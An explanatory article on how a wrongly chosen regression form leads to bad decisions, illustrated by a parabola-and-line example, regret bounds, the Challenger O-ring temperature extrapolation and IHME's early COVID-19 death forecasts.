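# Misspecified regression models and the worst-case harm of decisions based on them

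## How a wrong functional form leads to a wrong decision

In statistics, a regression model is a formula that predicts an outcome from known inputs, such as a person's income from years of schooling. The analyst picks the form of the formula, often a straight line, and uses data to set its adjustable numbers, called parameters. Governments, firms and hospitals use the predictions to decide how much of a chemical to permit, what to charge for a seat or whom to treat. When the true relation has a shape that no setting of the parameters can reproduce, the predictions contain an error that more data will not remove, and the error carries over into the decision. The resulting harm is often small, but in some cases it has no upper limit. An example with a parabola and a straight line shows how the two cases differ.

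### The basic terms

Y is the outcome, x is the inputs and E denotes an average. The *regression function*, f*(x) = E[Y | x], is the true average outcome at each value of the inputs. The *model class* is the set of functions that the analyst allows, such as all straight lines. *Misspecification* means that the regression function lies outside the model class. *Misspecification in Statistical Models* (2026), an online notebook page, gives a more general definition, in which a model is a family of probability distributions and is misspecified if the true distribution is not in the family. According to the page, there are very few situations in which anyone should expect a model to be right in this sense.

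The *best-in-class fit* is the member of the model class closest to the truth on the data's distribution, where "closest" usually means having the smallest average squared difference. The fitted model approaches it as data accumulate. Econometricians also call it the pseudo-true fit.

In this section, the model's error is in the shape of the regression function unless stated otherwise. Omitting an input is a different fault. The function f*(x) averages over everything that x omits, so an analyst who lacks an input can still get f*(x) exactly right for the inputs in hand. For this reason, *Models as Approximations II* (Buja, Brown and colleagues, 2019) rejects the phrase "omitted variables bias" in purely observational work. A regression with more inputs has different slopes from one with fewer, and neither set is the true one. The omission becomes a problem when someone acts on the regression.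 If factories with high chemical exposure also have old ventilation, then harm rises with exposure in the data partly because of the ventilation. An order that changes exposure alone will not have the effect that the curve predicts, however well the curve fits.

Wrong assumptions about noise, the scatter of individual outcomes around f*(x), can make a model's stated uncertainty wrong even when the fitted line is fine. *Coverage*, the share of outcomes that fall inside the model's stated prediction intervals, can then drop well below the promised 95%. Standard errors can also be wrong, partly because of the shape of the curve. In *Models as Approximations I*, Buja, Berk and colleagues (2014) regressed the number of homeless people in 505 Los Angeles census tracts on six features of the tracts. They computed the t-value for industrial land use (the slope divided by its standard error) in two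 ways. The textbook formula, which assumes a truly straight line and equal scatter everywhere, gave 2.82. A formula that assumes neither gave 1.53. The customary threshold is about 2, so only the first result would satisfy most journal readers. Even the second formula measures only how far the fitted line may lie from the best-in-class line, not how far the best-in-class line lies from the truth.

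### A parabola and a straight line

Suppose the true harm from an activity at level x is x², and the data contain no noise and evenly cover levels from 0 to 1. The analyst fits a straight line by least squares, which minimizes the average squared gap between the line and the data.

The slope of that line is the covariance of x and x² divided by the variance of x. Both equal 1/12, so the slope is 1. The line passes through the point of averages, where x is 1/2 and harm is 1/3, so the intercept is −1/6. The best-in-class fit is therefore x − 1/6.

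The line looks like a good fit. True harm minus the line's prediction is x² − x + 1/6, which is 1/6 at either end of the data and −1/12 in the middle. The mean square of this error is 1/180, or about 0.0056. Harm has a variance of 16/180 over these data, so the line accounts for 15/16 of it. That is an R-squared of about 0.94, higher than in many published regressions.

A planner now uses the line to apply a rule that lets the activity grow until predicted harm reaches 5. Setting x − 1/6 equal to 5 gives x = 5.17, so the planner approves that level. True harm there is 26.7. True harm reaches 5 when x is the square root of 5, about 2.24.

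The planner has made a *plug-in decision* by choosing the action that would be best if the fitted model were true. Manski (2019), in *Econometrics for Decision Making*, prefers the term "as-if optimization" because it makes clear that the decision-maker acts as if the model were correct. The planner has also *extrapolated*, which means predicting for inputs outside the range of the data.

The number 5 is not special. For a permitted harm of L, the planner approves x = L + 1/6, and the ratio of true to permitted harm is

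(L + 1/6)² / L = L + 1/3 + 1/(36L).

This is 5.3 at L = 5 and 100.3 at L = 100, and it grows without limit as the permitted harm rises. The fit on the data, including the R-squared, is the same in every case.

The same line does quite well for small caps. Any cap up to 5/6 keeps x between 0 and 1, where true harm exceeds the cap by at most 1/6. For caps between roughly 0.04 and 0.62, true harm is below the cap. The ratio rises sharply again as L approaches zero because its last term divides by L, but the excess harm there is never more than 1/36.

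That is one reason to measure bad decisions by differences. The *regret* of a decision is the value of the best available action minus the value of the action taken. Suppose each unit of x in the example also brings a known benefit of 2. The true net value is then 2x − x², which peaks at x = 1. The fitted line gives a net value of 2x − (x − 1/6) = x + 1/6, which always increases with x, so the plug-in decision is the highest feasible level. If that level is X ≥ 1, regret is (X − 1)², which is 0 when X is 1, 81 when X is 10, and 9,801 when X is 100.

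### Errors that more data cure, and one that they do not

A line fitted to a finite sample differs from the best-in-class line, x − 1/6, by an estimation error that shrinks as the sample grows. The distance between the best-in-class line and the parabola is called approximation error, or error of form, and it stays the same however large the sample is.

In the parabola example, the fitted line varies from sample to sample even though there is no noise, which textbook theory treats as the only source of such variation. Buja and colleagues split each outcome into the best line, the noise, and the nonlinearity, which is the gap between the regression function and the best line. When the inputs are drawn at random, the nonlinearity alone makes the fitted slope vary between samples. This variation shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the sample size, just as the variation from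 noise does. For the parabola, the slope typically deviates from 1 by about 0.32 divided by the square root of n, or about 0.03 with 100 observations and 0.003 with 10,000.

A larger sample makes the slope estimate more precise and narrows the standard errors, but the level the planner approves still converges to 5.17 rather than 2.24.

### Why it matters where the data lie

A least-squares line recovers a straight-line truth wherever the inputs fall, but if the truth is curved, the best line depends on which stretch of the curve the inputs cover. Buja and colleagues prove that two populations can share the same regression function f*(x) and still have different best-in-class lines if and only if f*(x) is not linear. They say that where the inputs fall affects the parameters, which reverses the usual phrasing.

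The planner's decision shifts accordingly. In the table, only the range of the data changes, while harm is always x² and the cap is always 5.

| Data spread evenly over | Best-in-class line | Mean squared error | Approved level | True harm there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | x − 1/6 | 0.0056 | 5.17 | 26.7 |
| 0 to 2 | 2x − 2/3 | 0.0889 | 2.83 | 8.0 |
| 1 to 2 | 3x − 13/6 | 0.0056 | 2.39 | 5.7 |
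| 2 to 3 | 5x − 37/6 | 0.0056 | 2.23 | 5.0 |

Three of the four lines fit their own data equally well, but one of these three leads to more than five times the permitted harm. The worst-fitting line has sixteen times the mean squared error of the others, yet it gives a much safer decision than the line in the first row. Fit is a poor guide to the quality of the decision here, and it matters far more whether the data cover the range in which the decision will fall.

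Berk, Buja and colleagues (2018), in *Assumption Lean Regression*, describe how the same effect can mislead someone who only wants to interpret a slope. In some industry, income might depend on education along one curve, identical for men and women, while the two groups have different levels of education. An analyst who fits a straight line to each group will find different slopes and will probably report that employers reward education differently by sex. The slopes differ only because the two groups are on different parts of the curve.

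A narrow range of inputs also hides the problem. Over an interval of width w, the mean squared error of the best line through the parabola is w⁴/180, so a range one tenth as wide has an error ten thousand times smaller. Any realistic noise then masks the curvature. Buja and colleagues point out that a model therefore has the best chance of looking correct when the data span a narrow range. They add that with many inputs, differences in where the data lie may become undetectable. One check, from their second paper, is to refit the model several times, giving extra weight to a different region of the inputs each time, and see whether the coefficients change.

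Machine-learning researchers use "covariate shift" to mean a change in the inputs while f*(x) stays fixed. According to *Double Debiased Covariate Shift Adaptation Robust to Density-Ratio Estimation* (2023), an analyst whose model class contains f*(x) can ignore the shift once the sample is large enough, but the shift is a serious problem if the class is misspecified. In the parabola example, if the analyst had allowed quadratic curves, noiseless data from 0 to 1 would have given x² exactly, and the planner would have stopped at 2.24. Extrapolation therefore did harm only in combination with the wrong functional form.

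### "All models are wrong"

Statisticians tend to answer such worries with George Box's remark that all models are wrong, but some are useful. According to SAS's *Did George Box say, "All models are wrong, but some are useful"?* (2025), Box wrote the first half in 1976, used the whole remark as a section heading in a paper for a 1978 workshop, and repeated it in a 1987 textbook with Norman Draper. The workshop paper, Box (1979), in *Robustness in the Strategy of Scientific Model Building*, uses the ideal gas law as an example. This law, which relates pressure, volume and temperature, is not exactly true of any real gas, but it is often a useful approximation, and its structure reflects how gas molecules behave. Box thought that obviously no model is true, and that the only interesting question is whether a model is illuminating and useful.

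Whether a wrong model is useful depends on the decision. The line x − 1/6 is useful for a planner with a cap of 0.5 but dangerous for one with a cap of 5. Planners cannot tell from Box's remark which case applies to them. In 1976 Box wrote that scientists should be "alert to what is importantly wrong", which is the right instruction but leaves "importantly" undefined. Berk and colleagues complain that analysts commonly quote the maxim with a shrug and carry on as if their results were useful. Buja and colleagues prefer to quote the statistician David Cox rather than Box. Cox found it unhelpful "just to say that all models are wrong", since the word "model" implies simplification.

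Manski argues that a model's usefulness depends on the decision it is used for, and that one should judge a decision rule by how it performs in every state of the world one considers possible, including those the model excludes. The largest regret the rule can incur across these states is its *maximum regret*. The common justification for plug-in decisions, that estimates converge to the truth in large samples, assumes a correct model, so it does not justify the planner's decision.

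A wrong model can still lead to the right decision. The line through zero with slope 2.24 fits the data between 0 and 1 badly, but it crosses the parabola exactly where harm equals 5, so a planner who caps harm at 5 could use it to choose the right x. This suggests choosing parameters for the decision instead of the fit. *Dissecting the Impact of Model Misspecification in Data-Driven Optimization* (Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues, 2025) compares the two approaches for problems such as ordering stock before demand is known. The usual approach fits the model first and then optimises, while the alternative picks the parameters whose decisions would have cost least on the observed cases. The paper proves that the alternative makes large regrets less likely when the model is clearly misspecified, but that the usual approach can do better when the model is nearly right. Both depend on the observed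 cases, so if none has x above 1, neither approach has any data on the harm at x = 5.

### Two limits on regret

A decision-maker can rely on a wrong model under either of two standard guarantees, which differ in what one has to know about the error.

The first uses the *uniform error*, the largest gap between model and truth over all inputs, which for a decision means all inputs that the decision-maker could choose. Suppose this gap is at most e. Let f* now measure value (minus harm, if harm is all that counts), let g be the fitted model, b the best action and p the plug-in action. Then

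f*(b) − f*(p) = [f*(b) − g(b)] + [g(b) − g(p)] + [g(p) − f*(p)].

The left side is the regret. On the right, the first and last brackets are at most e each, because the model's predictions never differ from the true values by more than e. The middle bracket is at most zero, because p has the highest predicted value of all actions. Regret is therefore at most 2e. It can reach 2e when the model undervalues the best action by e and overvalues another by e, so that their predicted values tie.

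For the parabola with levels restricted to the range 0 to 1, e is 1/6, so regret is guaranteed to be at most 1/3. The largest regret that actually occurs, across all possible benefits per unit of x, is 1/4, which is not far below that bound. The guarantee is even simpler for a planner with a cap. Predicted harm at the chosen level equals the cap, so true harm exceeds the cap by at most e.

The first guarantee's weakness is that it relies on the largest error at any input, which data do not usually reveal. An analyst can hope to estimate only an average error over inputs like those in the sample, so the second guarantee relies on that average instead.

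Let m be the fitted model's mean squared error on the data's distribution. Suppose decisions are made in many cases with different circumstances, so that they produce a distribution of inputs. Let C be a number such that no input occurs more than C times as often under the plug-in decisions or the best decisions as it does in the data. Splitting the regret as before shows that average regret is at most the average error at the best inputs plus the average error at the chosen ones. By the definition of C, the average squared error under either set of decisions is at most Cm. An average error is at most the square root of the average squared error, so each of the two terms is at most √(Cm), and **average regret is at most 2√(Cm)**.

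In *Offline Contextual Bandits with Overparameterized Models*, Brandfonbrener, Whitney and colleagues (2020) prove a version of this for learning from logged decisions, which are records of the action a system took in each case and what followed. If the old system gave every action a probability of at least τ in every case, then C is at most 1/τ and the regret is at most 2/√τ times the root mean squared error. If τ is 1%, the multiplier is 20. The theorem holds whatever the cause of the regression's error, including a wrong functional form or a small sample.

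In the parabola example, m is 1/180. If the planner's choices and the best choices are both distributed over the range 0 to 1 as the data were, C is 1 and the guarantee is 0.15. If both are spread evenly over the top tenth of the range, C is 10 and the guarantee weakens to 0.47. If even a small share of the choices lies above 1, where there are no data, no finite C exists and there is no guarantee. There is also no guarantee for a single choice at one exact point on a continuous scale, because the average error can be small even when the error at that point is large.

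Amortila, Cao and Krishnamurthy (2024), in *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning*, show that least squares can select a function whose errors fall in the worst possible place. Their construction needs only two candidate functions. As an illustration, suppose the first is off by 0.1 everywhere, while the second is exactly right on 96% of the data and off by 0.5 on the remaining 4%. Both have a mean squared error of 0.01, so least squares selects the second if its error is even slightly lower. If all the decisions then fall within that 4%, the squared error is 0.25, which is 25 times what the first candidate would have given. Even unlimited data would not change the selection, because the second candidate has the lower average error.

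The same paper proposes a remedy that compares candidate functions only on inputs where their predictions clearly differ, so accuracy in one region cannot offset a large error in another. The resulting squared error stays within a constant multiple of the best uniform error, whatever C is. But this requires the model class to contain a function that is close to the truth everywhere. The paper shows that if only the average error is known, no method that returns a member of the class can avoid the amplification. Straight lines fail the condition when the truth is x² and x is unbounded, because the gap between x² and any line grows without limit.

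It is hard to say in general how often C is infinite in real applications. *Estimating Unbounded Density Ratios* (2025) describes unbounded ratios as "quite common" and notes that most earlier theory assumed that the ratios were bounded.

### What "arbitrarily bad" requires

It takes two conditions together for a wrong functional form to cause unlimited regret.

Regret can grow without limit only if losses can. If the loss from the worst possible outcome is 10 more than the loss from the best, regret can't exceed 10, however wrong the model's predictions are. In the parabola example, harm has no such limit because it grows with the square of the activity, and the overshoot grows too.

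The decisions must also involve inputs for which the data don't limit the line's error. Here the error is at most 1/6 between 0 and 1, but it could be any size beyond 1. Suppose true harm were x² for x up to 1 and x² + 1,000(x − 1)³ for larger x. The observations, the fitted line and the approved level of 5.17 would all be the same as before, but true harm at that level would be about 72,000 instead of 26.7.

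Andrews, Barnhard and Carlson (2026), in *True and Pseudo-True Parameters*, show that even a researcher who knows the distribution of the data perfectly can put only a lower bound, and no upper bound, on how wrong the model is. In one of their examples, the researcher wants to know the probability of a yes-or-no outcome at two input values that never occur in the data. With no restriction on how wrong the model may be, any answer is compatible with any data. They also ask when a decision-maker with explicit prior beliefs would be content to act on the best-in-class fit. Within the class of beliefs they study, this happens in the limit where misspecification is assumed to be negligible, and the decision-maker must keep believing that it is as small as possible even after the data have shown the model to be badly wrong. The result no longer holds if the prior beliefs change slightly.

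A restriction from outside the data can restore a guarantee even if it is not exact. Suppose the planner has measured harm carefully up to x = 1, where it equals 1 and is rising at a rate of 2 per unit, and has good reason to think that this rate never increases by more than 4 per unit of x. At a distance d beyond the data, harm can then be at most 1 + 2d + 2d². This bound reaches the permitted maximum of 5 at d = 1, so the planner approves x = 2, where true harm is 4. The assumed limit of 4 is twice the parabola's true figure of 2, so the planner stops at x = 2 when 2.24 would have been allowed. The limit has to come from knowledge of how the harm arises, because no observation between 0 and 1 could have established it.

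## The Challenger launch: predicting O-ring damage far below the tested temperatures

On the evening of 27 January 1986, staff of NASA and the rocket manufacturer Morton Thiokol held a long telephone conference about the weather forecast for the space shuttle Challenger's launch from Florida the next morning. The forecast temperature for the joints of its booster rockets was 31°F. Earlier launches had taken place at temperatures from 53°F to 81°F. Predicting how the joints would behave therefore meant extrapolating 22 degrees below a record that spanned only 28 degrees.

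Each of the shuttle's two solid-fuel boosters consisted of segments that met at three "field joints". In each joint, a primary and a secondary rubber O-ring kept the hot gas in. Thiokol's engineers feared that cold rubber would seal too slowly, and the company at first advised NASA not to launch below 53°F. After NASA managers objected, Thiokol's managers conferred for half an hour and withdrew the advice. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds into its flight, and all seven crew members died. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that the seals in a joint of the right-hand booster had failed.

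### The flights missing from the chart

NASA had recovered the boosters from 23 of its 24 earlier flights. Seven of the 23 had damage in the field joints, and the chart used in the discussion showed only those seven. Cherry's *Challenger* reprints it from a 1989 paper by the statisticians Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley. On the chart, the flights at 53°F and 75°F each had damage in two joints, and the five at temperatures in between each had damage in one. The points form a shallow U, and a straight line fitted to them is almost exactly level. Participants concluded that the flight history showed no evidence of a temperature effect.

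They had left out the undamaged flights because they thought these added nothing about temperature, so the chart showed only how many joints were damaged on flights that had some damage. But the launch decision depended on how often damage occurred, and an undamaged flight is as informative about that as a damaged one. When the 16 undamaged flights are included, damage had occurred on 3 of the 19 flights with joints at 66°F or warmer and on all 4 flights at 63°F or below. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones would be about 1 in 250. The Presidential Commission made the same comparison and judged damage almost certain below 65°F, which is a strong conclusion to draw from four flights.

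The flight at 75°F did the most to hide the trend. Cherry wonders whether people would have read the chart correctly if that flight had had one damaged ring instead of two. Hot gas had blown past two of its primary O-rings without eroding them, whereas the other six flights all had erosion, in which the gas eats away the rubber. The 53°F flight had the same number of damaged joints as the 75°F flight. But according to his testimony to the Presidential Commission, Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly argued that night that the soot from the 53°F flight was blacker and covered a wider arc.

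### Fitting a curve to all 23 flights

Logistic regression, the standard tool for such data, predicts the probability p of a yes-or-no outcome. It models the natural logarithm of the odds, called the log-odds, as a straight line. The odds, p/(1 − p), run from 0 to infinity, so the log-odds can take any value, as a straight line can. A straight line for p itself would eventually go below 0 or above 1.

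A National Academies panel did this after the accident, as an illustration of method. The Committee on Shuttle Criticality Review and Hazard Analysis Audit's *An Improved Critical Item Risk Assessment Procedure* treats the six field joints of each flight as independent trials, 138 in all, and asks whether the primary O-ring eroded. Seven did. The model is

log-odds of erosion = a + bt + cs,

where t is the joint temperature in °F and s is the pressure, in pounds per square inch (psi), at which technicians had checked the joint for leaks. For any choice of a, b and c, the model assigns a probability to what happened on each flight. Multiplying these 23 numbers gives the probability of the whole record, and the fit is the choice that makes this product largest (the method of maximum likelihood). The committee obtained a = 7.8, b = −0.17 and c = 0.0024, with no statistically significant effect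 of pressure. At 200 psi, the pressure used for Challenger, the formula becomes

log-odds = 8.3 − 0.17t, so p = 1/(1 + e^−(8.3 − 0.17t)).

At 70°F the log-odds of erosion in a given joint are −3.6, a probability of about 0.03. At 53°F they are −0.71, a probability of 0.33, or two joints in six, which is how many eroded on the 53°F flight. At 31°F they are 3.03, a probability of 0.95. Each degree of cooling multiplies the odds by about 1.19, so the 22-degree drop from 53°F to 31°F multiplies them by 42.

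The result depends somewhat on what counts as damage. The University of Toronto's *Analysis of the Challenger O-Ring Failure Data* fits the regression, without the pressure term, to two commonly used versions of the data and gets 0.82 and 0.99 at 31°F. The version that gives 0.82 has nine damaged joints because it includes the two with blow-by at 75°F.

### A second curve that fits equally well

A curve that follows the logistic one down to 53°F and is level below that assigns the same probability to each of the 23 flights, so no test on the flight data could favour either curve. At 31°F, however, the logistic curve gives 0.95 and the other gives 0.33. The planner who fitted a line to a parabola could have found the curvature by examining the data more closely, but these two curves differ only below 53°F, where there are no data.

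The committee gave a 90% interval of 0.5 to 1 for the probability at 31°F. Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley had the same interval, which excludes 0.33 because they considered only logistic curves. They simulated many new flight records from their fitted logistic curve and fitted another logistic curve to each record. The spread of the resulting predictions reflects the uncertainty in estimating the parameters from 23 flights. In the committee's fit, for instance, the slope could plausibly lie anywhere between −0.28 and −0.06. But every logistic curve with a negative slope approaches 1 as the temperature falls, so the interval makes no allowance for a curve that levels off below 1.

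In 1991, the statistician Michael Lavine objected to the extrapolation. *Assessment and Propagation of Model Uncertainty* (Draper, 1995) summarises his analysis. Lavine tried other S-shaped curves, then dropped the curve altogether and assumed little more than that joints fail independently and that damage never becomes less likely as the temperature falls. Under those assumptions, every probability of damage from 0.33 to 1 at 31°F fits the flight data equally well. *Problems in Extrapolation Illustrated with Space Shuttle O-Ring Data* (Hoadley, Lavine and Dalal, 1991) continued the exchange. The 1989 paper did compare several alternative models before settling on the logistic curve with temperature alone, and its case against launching did not need a figure as high as 0.95.

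Draper then tried to make the interval account for uncertainty about the model's form. He gave six models equal prior probability and used the flight data to update those probabilities.

| Model | Average estimate at 31°F | Weight given the flights |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic in temperature | 0.90 | 0.286 |
| Probit in temperature | 0.85 | 0.300 |
| Complementary log-log in temperature | 0.97 | 0.282 |
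| Logistic in temperature and pressure | 0.88 | 0.064 |
| Logistic in temperature and its square | 0.54 | 0.063 |
| No temperature effect | 0.05 | 0.005 |

Probit and complementary log-log are alternative S-shaped curves. All the models except the last give nearly the same predictions over the temperatures of the actual flights. Averaging over the six models widens the 90% interval, which then runs from 0.33 to 1. Draper estimated that the single logistic model's prediction implied as much information about 31°F as observing three joints at that temperature would provide, while the averaged prediction implies about as much as observing one.

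Even one is arguably generous, since nobody had observed any. The list contains no curve that levels off just below 53°F, and an average over the list includes only the models on it. Draper concedes that the method offers no protection against something totally unexpected. An analyst could add such a curve. KIPAC's *Tutorial*, an exercise from an astrophysics institute, uses an S-shaped curve with parameters for its values in extreme cold and extreme heat. But with no flight below 53°F, the data can hardly determine the value in extreme cold.

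### From an eroded ring to a lost shuttle

Seven primary O-rings in field joints had eroded on flights before Challenger, and every crew had returned safely. To estimate the risk of disaster from erosion, the committee multiplied conditional probabilities, each the chance of one step given that the earlier steps had happened. The calculation for one joint at 31°F is as follows.

1. The primary O-ring erodes: 0.95, from the logistic curve.
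2. Hot gas blows past the eroded ring: 0.292, because this had happened to 7 of 24 eroded rings in the field joints and the similar nozzle joints.
3. The secondary O-ring erodes as well: 0.286, or 2 cases in 7.
4. The eroded secondary O-ring fails: an unknown number q, because no secondary ring had yet failed in flight.

The committee treated the loss of the shuttle as practically certain once both rings in a joint had failed. Each joint fails with probability 0.079q, so the chance that at least one of six joints fails is 1 − (1 − 0.079q)⁶, or 11% if q is 0.25 and 39% if q is 1.

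Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley estimated that the probability of a catastrophic field-joint failure was at least 13% at 31°F, and would have been about 2% if NASA had waited until it was 60°F. Setting q to 0.29 in the committee's formula gives both figures.

Only the first link in this chain varies with temperature. The committee found no statistically significant effect of temperature on the second and third, but one estimate used 24 rings and the other used 7, so only a very large effect would have been detectable. Holding those links constant down to 31°F is also an extrapolation, one that assumes a level line. Thiokol's engineers were worried about these later steps because they thought cold would slow the primary ring until the joint had opened too far for the secondary ring to seal. If they were right, 13% is too low even if the logistic curve for erosion is correct.

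### What the engineers knew about rubber

No analysis of the 23 flights could settle what would happen at 31°F, but the engineers also had results from a 1985 test. Thiokol had squeezed O-rings between metal plates, then pulled the plates apart about as fast as a joint opens during ignition. At 100°F the ring stayed in contact with the metal. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact when the test ended after ten minutes. The rings had far less time to seal in flight. In a letter quoted by the Presidential Commission, Thiokol expected the secondary ring to seal in the first 170 milliseconds after ignition and gave it only a slight chance after 330 milliseconds.

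Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, cited contrary evidence from two trials with cold gas. A full-size O-ring had sealed at 30°F, though in a test rig rather than a real joint. When someone in the conference asked Boisjoly to quantify his concern, he said that he had no data to do so and could say only that conditions were moving "away from goodness".

This evidence is fairly firm about the direction of the effect but vague about its size. The direction alone is still very useful. If erosion never becomes less likely as the temperature falls, its probability at 31°F is at least its probability at 53°F, which is about one in three. This restriction comes from the behaviour of rubber, not from the data, and the planner with the parabola needed a restriction of the same kind. However, the figure for 53°F depends heavily on the six joints of one flight.

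Maranzano and Krzysztofowicz (2008), in *Bayesian Reanalysis of the Challenger O-Ring Data*, propose to bring expert knowledge directly into the forecast. They reject logistic regression for predictions outside the range of the data and instead use a Bayesian model, which starts from a prior probability of damage and revises it according to the temperature. Experts supply the prior in a structured group discussion, and expert judgement also extends the model's other inputs to 31°F. The model gives a probability for each assumed strength of the temperature effect, and the decision-maker can pick a value or a lower bound from these. Maranzano and Krzysztofowicz argue that the model's structure remains correct at any temperature. This is an advantage over a fitted curve, but the probabilities at 31°F are then only as good as the experts' judgement, and the night before the launch the best-informed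 engineer felt unable to give a number.

*Modeling and Predicting Extrapolated Probabilities with Outlooks* (Fygenson, 2008, *Statistica Sinica*) separates uncertainty within the range of the data from uncertainty beyond it. Fygenson argues that data cannot resolve the second kind. He has decision-makers state how pessimistic or optimistic they are, then restricts the curves beyond the data to those that match the stated outlook. A pessimist and an optimist can share one analysis of the 23 flights and still report different probabilities of O-ring damage at 31°F.

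The journal's editorial, Xuming He's *Pessimistic Outlook with an Optimistic Outlook* (2008), reports that some discussants thought the proposal lacked a crucial ingredient, a loss function that does not depend on the model. Their point is a good one for Challenger, because a single pessimism setting can easily mix pessimism about the joint's rubber seals, which is a belief, with reluctance to risk seven lives, which is a preference. Someone who thinks the joint will probably hold may still have excellent reasons not to launch.

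### Whether the decision needed a curve

The table uses the chain of probabilities to show how much the choice of curve mattered. It holds q at 0.29 and changes only the curve for erosion. The last column is the extra risk of launching at 31°F instead of waiting for 60°F.

| Curve for erosion | Erosion per joint at 31°F | Loss of shuttle at 31°F | Loss of shuttle at 60°F | Extra risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
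| Logistic | 0.95 | 13% | 2% | 11 points |
| Logistic to 53°F, level below | 0.33 | 5% | 2% | 3 points |
| No temperature effect | 0.05 | 0.7% | 0.7% | none |

Waiting is the better choice whenever it does less harm than the extra risk of launching multiplied by the harm of losing the shuttle and its crew. Waiting is therefore justified if its harm is below 11% of that loss under the logistic curve, or below 3% under the level curve. The choice of curve matters only if the harm falls between those figures, and a day's postponement can hardly have done even 3% as much harm as losing a shuttle and seven lives. The accident did not show which curve is right, since a single disaster is compatible with a risk of 5% or of 13%.

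The third row is different because waiting gains nothing if temperature has no effect. The chart with seven points encouraged this reading, but the 16 missing flights are strong evidence against it, and Draper's analysis gives it a final weight of half a percent. He found that his wider interval strengthened the case against launching. For the decision, it was enough to infer from the data that damage became more frequent in the cold and that nothing suggested an improvement below 53°F. That is a much weaker inference than a correct curve at 31°F.

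Thiokol's engineers recommended staying within the temperature range of past flights, which did not depend on any curve. This is hard to follow as a general rule, because every programme has to go beyond its experience at some point, and the 53°F flight had itself been colder than any before it. Mulloy objected that the engineers were proposing a new launch criterion on the eve of a launch, and that with a limit of 53°F NASA might have to wait until April. This is a reasonable argument against a permanent limit, but a much weaker one against waiting for a warmer day while engineers tested the joint in the cold. The case for staying within the data was strong because the possible loss was enormous, the launch would be much colder than any before it, and a delay would have done little harm.

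Many accounts of the launch give statistics a minor role. According to the Presidential Commission, the engineers felt they had to prove the launch unsafe, whereas a contractor normally had to prove it was ready. A senior Thiokol manager told the vice-president for engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The senior NASA officials who approved the launch never learned that the engineers had objected, and the Commission thought it highly unlikely that they would have launched had they known all the facts. The trouble had also built up over years. Mulloy agreed, under questioning, that NASA had raised the amount of erosion it would tolerate as flights came back with more of it. Aerossurance, in *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, cites the statistician Edward Tufte's view that a chart of all the flights would probably have changed the decision, but doubts that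 anyone had gathered all the data in one place by the night before the launch.

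## Forecasting COVID-19 deaths with a bell-shaped curve

In late March 2020 the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), a research centre at the University of Washington, published forecasts of COVID-19 deaths in every US state for the next four months. It had fitted a bell-shaped curve to the deaths so far, although most states had not yet reached their peak. IHME had to predict how an epidemic would decline from data on how it had grown, much as Thiokol's engineers had needed a prediction for joints colder than any they had flown. Unlike the engineers, IHME could compare its predictions with new outcomes every day, so this is a good case for examining the checks that statisticians use to find a wrong functional form.

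### A curve that falls as fast as it rises

Standard epidemic models follow people as they move from being susceptible to being infected, and then to recovery or death. IHME's first model left transmission out. IHME's forecasting team (2020), in *Forecasting the Impact of the First Wave of the COVID-19 Pandemic*, argued that deaths were a firmer basis than case counts, which depended on how much each place tested, and that few transmission models had forecast a peak and a decline. The team therefore fitted a curve directly to each location's cumulative death rate:

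D(t) = (p/2) × [1 + erf(α(t − β))].

Here t is the number of days since the rate passed 0.31 deaths per million people, p is the final death rate, β is the day of the peak, and α sets how fast the epidemic runs its course. The Gaussian error function, erf, climbs from −1 to 1 in an S shape. Differentiating D gives the daily death rate,

d(t) = (pα/√π) × exp(−α²(t − β)²),

which is a bell curve centred on β. Deaths ten days after the peak must equal deaths ten days before it, and the final toll must be twice the toll at the peak.

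According to *Appendix B* (2020), the paper's technical supplement, the team first tried a logistic curve, then switched to the error function because it fitted better. The team saw the "rigid assumptions" of such formulas as an advantage because they make forecasts more stable, but they do so whether or not the epidemic follows the formula.

Data from before a peak contain little information about β or p. IHME linked β to how soon a state had imposed distancing measures. It first estimated this link from Wuhan, the only place whose epidemic had run its course, and by mid-April it had 13 locations past their peak. IHME also assumed that every state would soon adopt the full set of measures and keep them in place.

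The total death toll can depend heavily on how deaths decline after the peak. Suppose, as a made-up example, that daily deaths rise along a bell curve with a standard deviation of ten days and peak at 2,000. If they fall along the same curve, about 50,000 people die in total. If they instead halve every four weeks after the peak, about 106,000 die. The two curves are identical up to the peak, but thirty days later the first gives 22 deaths a day and the second about 950.

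By April the team saw that many real peaks were lopsided or wider than a bell. For locations with enough data, it began to fit a weighted sum of 13 copies of the fitted bell, with centres two days apart. The sum can follow a long, flat peak, but the last copy peaks only 12 days after the original, and after that the forecast must fall about as steeply as a single bell.

### The forecasts and the deaths that followed

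| Forecast released | US deaths by early August | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Late March | 81,114 | 38,242 to 162,106 |
| 13 April | about 68,000 | 30,188 to 175,965 |
| 17 April | 60,308 | 34,063 to 140,381 |
| 4 May (new model) | 134,475 | 95,092 to 242,890 |

By 20 April, when the current forecast was 60,308 deaths, more than 40,000 Americans had already died, according to Fox News' *Dr. Murray addresses concerns over COVID-19 models being used to guide policy*. The forecast therefore implied about 20,000 more deaths over the next fifteen weeks. Roughly 2,000 people a day were dying that month, so the country reached that number in about ten days. The toll was above 68,000 on 4 May and had reached 107,000 by the end of the month. It passed 150,000 before the end of July, a total within the forecast interval from late March but above the one from 17 April.

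IHME built the model for hospitals. The University of Washington's own hospital system used it to plan, postponing non-urgent surgery and converting beds. In late March, IHME forecast that the country would be short of 61,509 hospital beds on 15 April (quoted in Nautilus, 2020), but by mid-April it had cut the estimated peak shortfall to 9,079. A forecast that was too high probably did hospitals limited harm, because a hospital that prepares too many beds loses revenue and delays some operations, whereas patients may die if it prepares too few.

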